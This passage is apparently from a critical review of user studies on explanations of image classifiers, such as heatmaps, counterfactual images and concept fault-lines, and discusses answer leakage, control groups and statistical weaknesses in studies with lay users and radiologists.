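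A low score on this strict test would not prove that the explanations taught nothing. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, and a lay user may understand that cloudiness matters but be unable to judge it in an unaltered X-ray.

Another option is to reveal the classifier's answer first and ask about a modified input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this format, called counterfactual simulation, to evaluate explanations of language models. A participant could see an X-ray that the classifier labelled pneumonia, study the explanation, and then predict the classifier's answer for a version with half the cloudiness removed. The participant already knows the original answer, so the explanation can't leak it. About half of the modified versions should keep the original label, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so that always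 answering "it changes" scores only about 50%. They should also differ from any counterfactual image shown in the explanation, or the participant could answer by matching the pictures.

Using more than two classes would weaken the leak. With k equally common classes, a random guess is right with probability 1/k. A viewer who recognises the class of the counterfactual can rule it out and guess among the rest, which raises the probability to 1/(k − 1). This is an increase from 50% to 100% with two classes, from 33% to 50% with three, and from 14% to 17% with seven. The category that Mertes and colleagues dropped from the pneumonia dataset could serve as a third class. Some information would still leak, because a viewer who sees cloudiness disappear can infer that the original class involved cloudiness.

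A control group could see differences between the classes that have nothing to do with the classifier. The plain CycleGAN can produce such images. The experimenters would have to decide which way to change each X-ray:

- If they change it away from the classifier's answer, the direction gives away that answer, as it does with a real counterfactual. Following it would give 12 correct predictions out of 12. If this group predicted as well as the counterfactual group, leakage would be enough to explain the scores.
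- If they change it away from the dataset's label, the direction gives away the diagnosis instead. Following it would give only six correct predictions. If people in this group still described cloudiness as often as the counterfactual group did, the descriptions would reflect what pneumonia looks like, not what the classifier uses.

The researchers would need to make the changes equally visible in both generators' images, since a fainter change would also leak less.

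Researchers need to know the classifier's rule to write the scoring key. They can plant a rule, for example by adding a small marker to every pneumonia X-ray in the training set, and then check that the classifier's answer changes when they add or remove the marker. The check is necessary because, as Baer and colleagues point out, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the intended feature. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the classifier's decisions with a known rule. They also placed the decisive feature at a random position so the location of the highlighting could not reveal the answer.

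An even better test would compare two classifiers that give the same answers on the X-rays in the experiment, one by following the marker and the other by following cloudiness. People who understand the explanations should then describe the two classifiers differently, while people who only know what pneumonia looks like would describe both the same way. With five groups (LRP, LIME, counterfactuals, one version of the class-difference control and no explanation) and the 37 people per group that Mertes and colleagues planned for, this would take 185 participants per classifier, or 370 in total.

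## What lay users learned from heatmaps and counterfactuals on non-medical images

Studies with photographs of animals, leaves and shoes include some of the safeguards that the X-ray experiment lacked. In several, participants no longer saw the explanation when they made their predictions. Most included a group that saw no explanations, and in some the researchers knew which feature the classifier relied on. None compared LRP, LIME and a generated counterfactual image in one experiment, so each can test only part of the X-ray result.

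### LRP heatmaps for cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar pictures and the network's results for them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw an LRP heatmap for each example. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answer.

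The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, or 8.5 out of 14 photographs, and the group without them predicted 55.1%, or 7.7 photographs (p = 0.045). The effect size d is about 0.5, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to 11 percentage points. The heatmaps did not make people more confident.

Both scores are also less impressive than they look, because a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times falsely. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right, expecting a correct result in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly, but for only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the missed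 animals.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. In the heatmap group, 83.9% of these were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% in the other group. The rest were general properties such as background, colour or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing the marked features helped so little. A heatmap doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were missing, it can't mark properties of the whole image such as contrast or lighting, and it highlights very little when the network has missed the animal.

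People in the heatmap groups of the X-ray experiment also named the places they had seen marked. But their heatmaps showed only evidence for the class, while the cat and horse heatmaps also showed evidence against it, in blue. The participants in the animal study also all had a technical background. Even with both advantages, they found the network hard to predict, so adding a second colour to the X-ray heatmaps would probably not have closed the gap.

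The study has no LIME group because most people in the pilot studies preferred LRP, which traces object contours, to LIME, which highlights patches. That preference doesn't show which method they would have learned more from.

### When it helps to know where the classifier looks

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps on three tasks with 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Depending on their group, they saw the study images with a heatmap from one of six attribution methods, with no explanation, or with a dummy map. The dummy map marked conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention. Participants saw no explanations during the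 tests but could look back at the study images.

In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the first and third tasks, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, as in the X-ray experiment. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three tests, calculated from the published scores.

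| Task | No explanation | Dummy map | Lowest heatmap group | Highest heatmap group | Methods significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 66% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 80% | 85% | 3 of 6 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 54% | 60% | 0 of 6 |

The heatmaps for the dogs are easy to learn from because the marked location almost tells the viewer the rule. A viewer who sees the snow marked instead of the animal can look for snow in the next photograph. With the foxes, a heatmap might mark the ears of both species, but the viewer still has to work out how the ears differ. Colin and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". They compared the marked regions of the two classes using a standard estimate of how similar people find two images. The heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike.

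This supports Mertes and colleagues' explanation for the X-ray result, because clear and cloudy lungs occupy the same part of the picture. However, it is only a correlation across three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Heatmaps can help people with unfamiliar images. Most online workers know no more about leaf veins than about radiology, yet the best heatmaps raised their scores on the leaf task by about 10 percentage points. Perhaps they learned which part of the leaf to compare and could then see the difference themselves.

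The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network, had the highest score for the dogs and the lowest for the foxes. Saliency, which colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output, gave no significant benefit for the dogs but was among the best for the leaves. So a ranking of attribution methods from one dataset, including any ranking of LRP and LIME, may not hold for another.

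Colin and colleagues did not test LRP or LIME, but they did test related methods. Gradient × Input, which gives the same result as LRP's z-rule in a simple ReLU network, did not significantly help on any task. Occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, helped on the task with dog images. The comparisons are loose because Mertes and colleagues combined the z-rule with another rule, and LIME hides many patches at once.

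### Counterfactuals made of concepts

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) introduced a counterfactual explanation called a fault-line, which lists the smallest set of recognisable features that would have to be added to an image or removed from it for the classifier to assign the image to another class. For the classifier to classify a goat as a sheep, for example, the fault-line is to add wool and remove the beard and horns. The program does not draw the altered animal. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added a dialogue in which the program selects fault-lines to suit what the user already seems to understand. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else believes.

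To find a fault-line, the program first groups image patches that the network treats as similar, and each group becomes a concept such as stripes or wool. It then looks for the concepts to remove and add by minimising

α · D(δ_pred, δ_alt) + β · ‖δ_pred‖₁ + λ · ‖δ_alt‖₁

Here δ_pred records which concepts of the predicted class to remove, and δ_alt which concepts of the other class to add. D is small when these changes raise the other class's score above the predicted class's score. The last two terms penalise every concept used, and α, β and λ set the weight of each part. The program changes the activations in the network's last convolutional layer, so it does not need to produce a realistic image.

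Unlike the other everyday-image studies, this one included both LRP and LIME. Participants studied 25 photographs with the classifier's answers and one type of explanation, and then saw eight new photographs without either. The main groups had 12 non-experts each, recruited from a university's pool of psychology participants, or five people with experience in computer vision. The comparison also covered three newer methods:

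- TCAV estimates how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class.
- CEM identifies features whose presence or absence is decisive.
- CVE shows which regions of the image would have to change to give another class.

The outcome was "justified trust", in per cent:

| Explanation in the study phase | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| LRP | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| LIME | 46.1 | 42.1 |
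| TCAV | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| CVE | 50.9 | 64.5 |
| CEM | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Fault-lines chosen at random | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Fault-lines chosen for the user | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Justified trust is close to a prediction score, and a high score doesn't mean that people felt more trust. Akula and colleagues define it as the percentage of correctly classified images that a person expects the classifier to get right, plus the percentage of misclassified images that the person expects it to get wrong. Someone who tossed a coin would get about 50% on each part. But they put random guessing at 6.6%, or about one in 15, and describe the test as identifying the class that the classifier predicted. The scores therefore look more like the share of images for which people picked that class from a list of about 15.

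Personalising the choice of fault-lines explains little of the gain. It added three points for non-experts and four for experts, while non-experts given randomly chosen fault-lines were still 23 points ahead of those given LIME and 38 ahead of those given LRP. It is unclear from the article whether the group with random fault-lines also used the interactive display, so interaction may also have contributed.

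The effect of the counterfactual is harder to separate from the effect of the concepts. Non-experts scored only five points higher with CVE, the closest of these methods to a counterfactual image, than with LIME. TCAV, which uses concepts without a counterfactual, did about as well as CVE. The large gain came from combining concepts with a counterfactual, as fault-lines do. A fault-line such as "add wool" is also easy to remember and apply to a new photograph. The researchers had also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, but they mention no similar clean-up for the heatmaps.

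The reported precision isn't plausible either. The article gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points for the 12 non-experts who averaged 72.1%. If the eight test images counted equally, individual scores would move in steps of 12.5 points, and a group with that average would have a standard deviation of at least five points. Either the scoring had more parts than the article describes, or the figure isn't a standard deviation. The 23-point gap between the two groups of 12 could still be real, but the published spreads make it look far more certain than it is.

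Follow-up tests on two other networks gave similar results. On ResNet-50, non-experts scored 26.9% with LIME, 38.1% with CVE and 54.2% with random fault-lines. Each group of non-experts had only four people, so these tests add little evidence.

In the X-ray experiment, people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with either kind of heatmap. With non-medical images, non-experts rated the counterfactual methods CVE and CEM no higher than LIME on any of five satisfaction scales, although they scored slightly better when using those two than when using LIME. Fault-lines got the highest ratings. People may like a counterfactual only when they can see at once what it changes.

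Akula and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two classifiers. Participants saw predictions and explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50 for images that both had classified correctly. The group shown personalised fault-lines identified ResNet-50 as the better classifier, with an average confidence of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the groups shown LIME and CVE did not. This is closer to a test of calibrated trust than the two statements in the X-ray experiment, but each group again had only four people.

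### Counterfactual images against a grid of examples

A generated counterfactual may add nothing if a classifier's answers for enough images already show what it responds to. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* with invented animals made of blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on "Peeky" and outwards on "Stretchy". Participants had no prior knowledge to draw on, and the researchers could control every feature of the images.

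Some images showed animals with slightly ambiguous legs, and the dataset had two deliberate biases. Among animals with ambiguous legs, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Animals with clearly inward legs had mostly cube-shaped blocks, and those with clearly outward legs had rounder ones. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

After training the network, the researchers changed one feature at a time to see what it had learned. Changing the legs switched the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1%, and changing the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background colour switched it in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. These results gave the researchers a tested standard for judging users' answers, which the X-ray experiment lacked.

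The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image. It first converts an image x into features z = φ(x), then calculates the score wᵀz + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To make a counterfactual, the program moves the features along w and converts them back:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The score changes by the step size α multiplied by wᵀw, the sum of the squared weights. The classifier produces the altered image, so no separate generator can introduce other changes. Participants saw rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other.

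A second group saw a grid of 50 unaltered images in five columns, from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". A third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, each shown as example images with highlighted regions. The researchers recruited 80 people for each group, all with an academic degree, and kept 192 in total after removing those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Participants could use the explanations while judging whether each of five features was relevant to the system. The explanations could not directly reveal the answers, because the questions were about features rather than the class of a particular image.

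| Feature | Relevant? | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | no | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | no | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.441). The counterfactual group did significantly better on the legs and the colour, but significantly worse on the background. Sixt and colleagues preregistered the overall comparison but not the comparisons for single features, so the single-feature results are more tentative.

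The counterfactuals helped users see that colour mattered because they showed a weak tendency as a visible change. In all three groups, many people who looked for a rule without exceptions dismissed colour when they found both blue and red animals in the same class. In a counterfactual, the same animal changes colour as it moves from one class to the other.

The background in the counterfactuals changed slightly, although it hardly mattered to the classifier. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing this, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant. The size of the changes also did not reflect how much each feature mattered. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position, yet changing the legs switched the classifier's answer about ten times as often. People who see a lung clear and a rib become fainter in a counterfactual X-ray could make the same mistake and conclude that the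 classifier relies on both. The scoring in the X-ray experiment would not have detected this.

The concept group got 32.2% of its answers right, below the 50% expected from guessing. One participant saw the whole animal highlighted and wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". People had the same difficulty with the X-ray heatmaps, though this study had no LRP or LIME group. The extracted concepts were also only weakly related to the classifier's output, so part of the failure may be due to those concepts rather than to highlighting itself.

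A hospital could make a similar grid from real X-rays, sorted by the classifier's pneumonia score. It would need no generator, and the images could not contain invented tissue. But lungs and ribs vary more between patients than these animals do, so a lay user might find it harder to see what the images in a column have in common. It would be useful to repeat the X-ray experiment with a comparison group that sees a grid.

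### What the shoe study adds

The shoe counterfactuals did not significantly improve predictions, possibly because they differed too little from the original images for people to notice. Mertes and colleagues trained the generator to keep each image similar to the original, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which roughly matches how people perceive similarity. The counterfactuals had an average SSIM of 0.90, where 1 means identical.

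The alterfactual images in the same study address the problem that misled people about the background of the block animals. Formally, an alterfactual is the altered image a that differs most from the original x while meeting two conditions:

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

M is the classifier's answer, B is its decision boundary, and d is distance. The second condition excludes changes that leave the answer the same but bring it closer to changing. An alterfactual of a boot might change its colour or shaft width to show that these features did not affect the decision.

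A neural network's decision boundary is difficult to calculate, so Mertes and colleagues estimated it with a simpler classifier trained on the network's internal activations. They acknowledge that relevant features can change even when the distance to the boundary doesn't, for instance if two changes cancel each other out. The block animals would be a better test than the shoes of whether alterfactuals teach people which features are irrelevant, since people made many mistakes about the animals' features.

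### The designs side by side

| Study | Classes | Planted rule or ordinary training | Comparison group | Explanation visible at the test? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | cat or horse, detected or not | ordinary training | same examples without heatmaps | no | small benefit from LRP |
| Colin and colleagues, dogs | husky, wolf | planted background | no explanation, dummy map | no | large benefit from the best heatmaps |
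| Colin and colleagues, leaves | two plant families | ordinary training | no explanation, dummy map | no | moderate benefit from the best heatmaps |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | kit fox, red fox | ordinary training | no explanation, dummy map | no | no benefit from heatmaps |
| Akula and colleagues | 80 kinds of object | ordinary training | no explanation, LRP, LIME and others | no | fault-lines far ahead, CVE slightly ahead of LIME |
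| Sixt and colleagues | two invented animals | planted colour and shape | grid of sorted images | yes | no overall benefit from counterfactuals |
| Mertes and colleagues | ankle boot, sneaker | ordinary training | no explanation | yes | no significant benefit from counterfactuals |

Counterfactuals can help people without leaking the answers to a prediction test. In the table, fault-lines had a large advantage even though the researchers had removed them before the test, while the study detected no advantage for the shoe counterfactuals, which stayed visible. Leakage may still have inflated the X-ray scores.

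How much room people had to improve may matter more. Non-experts without explanations scored 21.4% on the 80 kinds of object, so almost any useful hint could raise their scores. People already got 80.8% right with the grid of block animals, and the shoes needed little explanation. Lay users know little about X-rays, so a counterfactual could plausibly teach them more about lungs than about shoes.

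The fox images are probably the closest match to the X-rays, because the marked regions look similar in both classes and the classifier was wrong on half the images. Heatmaps neither helped nor significantly harmed people's predictions on the fox images. If the same was true of the X-rays, the heatmap groups did about as well as people without explanations would have, and the counterfactual group's lead was mostly a real improvement in prediction, whether it came from understanding or from leakage.

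## Other studies of explanations on medical images

Mertes and colleagues tested counterfactuals on one disease and one classifier. Other researchers have shown lay users explanations of gut and skin images. None of the studies of lay users below compared a heatmap with a counterfactual image, and most asked people to diagnose the patient or rate their confidence instead of predicting the classifier's answer. However, two of them compared people's trust in the classifier with its actual performance, which the X-ray experiment did not do.

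### LIME on images from inside the gut

In video capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a tiny camera that films the digestive tract. One examination can produce ten hours of video, which someone has to search for signs of bleeding. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapic, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to label single frames as bleeding or normal, and it labelled 98.6% of the validation frames correctly. They then tested three attribution methods on 60 people from non-medical backgrounds, 20 for each method. The participants came from a university, 54 had a background in science or technology, and 29 had already heard of explainable AI.

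One group saw LIME explanations. Another saw SHAP, which divides the classifier's output among the image patches using a rule from game theory for sharing credit fairly. The last group saw Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which also rates patches but, unlike LIME, doesn't fit a simple model to the classifier. The LIME and CIU pictures outlined only the area that supported a class. The SHAP pictures covered both classes and showed evidence for a class in green and evidence against it in red.

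After four practice images, each person diagnosed 16 images without help, then the same 16 with explanations but without the classifier's answer. Finally, each person judged whether 12 more explanations were correct, five of which were not.

| Average per person | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
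| p-value for the change | 0.738 | 0.464 | 0.158 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes spent on the study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

No method significantly improved participants' diagnoses, but participants had little room to improve because they already got about 14 of the 16 right. Lay people know what blood looks like, which makes this task much easier for them than finding pneumonia on an X-ray. Knapic and colleagues also used a statistical test for separate groups, although the same people made both sets of diagnoses. A test on each person's own change would usually detect smaller effects. But the explanations always came second, so any gain could also be due to practice.

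In their abstract, Knapic and colleagues write that CIU supported people's decisions better than LIME and SHAP did. The p-values for these comparisons are 0.120 and 0.073, so neither difference is significant. With explanations, the CIU group was 0.75 images ahead of the LIME group, but it had already been 0.35 ahead before anyone saw an explanation.

The evidence that CIU is better than LIME is stronger in the test with the incorrect explanations. Knapic and colleagues report two p-values for this difference, 0.018 in a table and 0.120 in the text. The 0.120 is probably the value for the diagnoses, repeated by mistake, because they also list a one-sided value of 0.009, which is half of 0.018. However, they tested seven hypotheses without correcting for multiple tests, and the Holm correction would raise 0.018 to about 0.13.

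It is also unclear how well this test measures people's understanding of the classifier. The researchers checked the explanations against areas of bleeding that a physician had approved. A participant could therefore reject an explanation just by noticing that the outline missed the blood, even if the classifier had used the outlined area.

The SHAP group took about 50% longer than the LIME group. It was also the only group that did worse with explanations, though the difference was not significant. Knapic and colleagues suspect that the SHAP pictures were harder to interpret, which fits the confusion over negative evidence in the pilot study for the X-ray experiment. Yet the SHAP group was significantly more satisfied than the LIME group.

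Within the LIME group, more satisfied participants made fewer correct diagnoses (rank correlation −0.52), while within the SHAP group they made more (0.48). With 20 people per group and dozens of correlations tested, either result could be due to chance. Still, they don't support treating satisfaction as a sign that an explanation helps.

### Synthetic skin lesions as examples

Lay people find it harder to distinguish types of skin lesion than to see blood. *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) explains a classifier for eight types of lesion by generating images of other lesions to compare with the patient's. The classifier gives some of these images, called exemplars, the same label as the patient's image, and gives the others, called counter-exemplars, a different label.

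The method, ABELE, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers (256 here) and rebuild an image from such a list. ABELE produces an explanation in several steps:

1. It compresses the patient's image and generates many similar lists of numbers around it.
2. It discards lists that a discriminator finds implausible, turns the rest into images and has the classifier label them.
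3. It fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, that predicts these labels from the numbers.
4. It generates exemplars that satisfy the rule for the patient's label, and counter-exemplars that satisfy a rule for another label.

Like LIME, ABELE fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one image, but the variations it uses are complete synthetic lesions instead of copies of the image with patches hidden. A counter-exemplar resembles a counterfactual image because it is a nearby image with a different label. But it may not look like the same lesion with one feature changed, so the viewer may have more differences to sort through.

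The survey had 156 participants, of whom 94% had a scientific background and 27% had studied medicine or dermatology. For each of ten cases, they first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars and chose between two possible types. People without specialist knowledge chose correctly 78.7% of the time, and those with medical training 91.3%. Guessing would give 50%, but Metta and colleagues did not measure how well people did without the synthetic images. Participants may also have matched the lesion to the pair it resembled most, which is a useful skill for diagnosis but doesn't require knowing how the classifier works.

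Participants then saw a lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation. Average confidence rose from 67.69% to 77.12%. The published ratings for single images show similar average increases of about nine points for both experts and non-experts. The survey had no group that rated the label twice without an explanation, or with irrelevant pictures, so some of the increase could come from being asked again or from seeing any kind of support. Confidence rose in every age group except people over 55, whose confidence started low and fell.

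The classifier was right about nine of the ten images. The researchers deliberately included one wrong label, for the sixth image, along with misleading exemplars and counter-exemplars. Confidence rose most for that image. The table shows it separately from the others, using averages calculated from the published ratings.

| Average confidence | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
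| Non-experts, nine correct labels | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Non-experts, the wrong label | 54.4 | 76.3 |
| Experts, nine correct labels | 73.2 | 80.7 |
| Experts, the wrong label | 39.2 | 61.8 |

Before seeing the explanations, non-experts were 14.5 points less confident in the wrong label than in the correct ones. Afterwards the gap was less than one point, so the explanations almost removed the one sign that non-experts could tell a bad classification from a good one. Experts remained more sceptical, but their gap also narrowed, from 34 points to 19.

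A single wrongly labelled image is weak evidence for a general effect. Non-experts were initially almost as doubtful about one of the correctly labelled images, at 56.9, so their low initial rating for the wrong label may not reflect real insight. Ratings that start low also have more room to rise, and confidence in another correctly labelled image rose by 20 points. All 20 expert averages are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole-number ratings would be, so the expert figures may come from only five of the roughly 42 participants with medical training.

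Metta and colleagues also report that medical experts' confidence fell after the wrong advice, from 78.0% over the first five images to 64.0% over the last four. Nobody told participants that the advice was wrong, and the later images may have been harder. The seventh image came immediately after the one with the wrong advice, yet experts gave it an average of 94.0 before they saw its explanation. This was their second-highest initial rating in the survey.

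Experts and non-experts both rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars. Metta and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier had eight classes, and that the two kinds might be about equally useful with only two. With eight classes, a counter-exemplar shows only one of seven alternatives. The large advantage of counterfactuals on a two-class pneumonia task may therefore not carry over to a skin app. This evidence is only suggestive, because people rated how helpful the pictures felt and the survey did not test each kind separately.

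### Trust and accuracy over 15 skin lesions

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, set out to measure calibrated trust directly. They recruited 418 people in the UK, balanced by sex, age and region, and asked each of them to judge 15 predictions from a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. With each photograph, participants saw three kinds of information:

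- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which falls when the image is unlike those the classifier learned from
- a heatmap, with an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert

The heatmap came from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that gradually turns a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's influence on the output along the way.

The researchers varied the introduction and the set of 15 cases. In the introduction, one group saw no example predictions, and others saw two confident ones, two unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the classifier's output. Each of the five sets of cases included at least one confident mistake and some cases with conflicting information, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score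 of 11.

After each case, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated accuracy earned a bonus. Participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole before and after the cases.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the classifier's performance. If someone's trust averaged 70 and the classifier was right on 60% of that person's cases, the gap would be 10 points. They repeated this with other performance measures, such as recall, the share of melanomas the classifier detected. The next table gives the percentage of variation in the ratings and gaps that they could attribute to the set of cases and, in addition, to the introduction.

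| | Ratings: set of cases | Ratings: introduction | Gaps: set of cases | Gaps: introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | 0.2 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Trust case by case | 6.4 | 5.4 | 30.6 | 3.2 |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8 | 5.0 | 33.1 | 3.1 |

The set of cases explains far more of the variation in the gaps than the introduction does. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the gaps could differ between sets even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated every prediction 70, and the classifier was right on 70% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, the gaps would be 0 and 20 points, and the set of cases would explain all the variation in them. If people had tracked the quality accurately, the ratings would have varied between sets and the gaps would have been small in all of them.

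The case-by-case ratings are better evidence that the cases had an influence. They varied somewhat with the set of cases, though about as much as with the introduction. The variation between sets may reflect the displayed scores more than the classifier's accuracy, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

It is also unsurprising that trust did not become better calibrated with experience, because participants never learned which of the 15 predictions were right and so had little basis for adjusting their trust. The evidence on this point is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Ventura and colleagues tried to model how the gaps changed over the 15 cases, but the models did not produce reliable results. They could analyse the level of trust, which fell slightly over time, but this decline was no longer significant once they took the introduction into account. The study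 therefore found no sign of learning, but it doesn't show that people can't learn from experience.

Telling people about the classifier's weaknesses did not make them trust it less. Trust in individual predictions averaged about 73 out of 100 in the group warned about rotation and blurring, and about 67 in the group that saw no examples. The introductions for these two groups also differed in other ways. The group that saw one confident and one unconfident example, but no warning, averaged about 71, not significantly different from 73. Seeing examples probably raised trust, and the warning itself probably had little effect.

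People's ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 for trustworthiness and accuracy, and 0.87 for trust and accuracy. Participants may have moved three adjacent sliders to about the same place without considering each question, or they may not distinguish the three ideas. In either case, researchers lose little by asking only "How likely is this prediction to be right?" They can compare the answers with the classifier's record, which they can't do for "Do you trust it?" because that question has no correct answer.

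For the questionnaire about the whole system, however, a person's general readiness to trust was the only characteristic Ventura and colleagues included that predicted the final score. Participants in the X-ray experiment were also asked about their trust in the whole system, so differences in readiness to trust within each group would have made any effect of the explanations harder to detect.

The study found that lay users who saw a heatmap, a melanoma score and a reliability score together still had trouble judging how much to trust a classifier. Every participant saw the heatmap, so the study can't show whether it improved or worsened anyone's calibration.

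### Sketches in place of heatmaps

If lay users can't tell what matters inside a highlighted area, a program could draw it for them. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, generate a line drawing of the features behind a prediction. Their network first predicts recognisable concepts and uses them to predict the class. It makes a heatmap for each concept, extracts lines from the photograph and favours those in the highlighted areas. It then adjusts the strokes over 1,000 rounds to minimise

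L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 · cos(s, y) + 0.01 · κ

Here s is the sketch, x is the masked line drawing taken from the photograph, and y is the name of the predicted class. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, converts each into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The last term, κ, penalises sharply curved strokes. The program drops the term for the class name in the final 30% of the rounds so that finer details can appear.

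Zhang and colleagues report that these sketches depicted the symptoms of skin lesions more coherently and gave lay people more help with diagnosis. They also tested the method on facial expressions, which lay users know well. In one experiment, 176 online participants saw pictures for a fraction of a second and named the expression. At the shortest duration, a thirtieth of a second, their answers matched the AI's label significantly more often with sketches than with photographs. Longer viewing did not help when heatmaps were shown without the photograph underneath. In interviews, people also found such heatmaps unhelpful because they could not see any part of the face.

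These results concern how quickly a picture conveys the AI's answer, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from predicting what the AI will do. The program adjusts the sketch to better match the name of the predicted class, so some answer leakage is part of the design. It also uses steps outside the original classifier to draw the sketch, so the researchers call it a rationalisation and not an account of the classifier's internal workings. If the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the program would favour strokes that make the mole look like melanoma. A lay user might find that sketch clear and convincing, but Zhang and colleagues' facial-expression experiment did not examine this risk.

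### Two radiologists and 240 X-rays

Studies with clinicians can include checks that would make no sense with lay users. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which physicians ranked the features they considered most important for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before they saw LIME's explanations. Their ranking provides a medical standard for judging the explanations, and patients could not supply such a ranking.

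Radiologists can also judge whether a chest X-ray classifier has responded to a real sign of disease. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives detailed results from the Gifsplanation experiment with two radiologists and 240 X-rays. The classifier's findings covered six conditions, and half of the findings were false positives, meaning that the classifier had reported a condition that was absent. For each X-ray, the radiologists rated their confidence in the finding from 1 to 5, once with three heatmaps and once with a counterfactual. All three heatmaps came from gradient methods, so the experiment did not test LRP or LIME. The counterfactual was a short looping video in which the suspicious feature faded away, with a heatmap of the changes beside it.

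With counterfactuals, confidence in correct findings was 0.15 points higher (p = 0.01). Confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.57). Both differences are small compared with their variation between X-rays, which was about one point each.

One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that counterfactuals helped the radiologists separate correct findings from false ones. That would require a reliable difference between the two increases. They differ by 0.11 points, and the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could easily have produced the difference. This estimate treats the ratings as independent, though they came from just two people.

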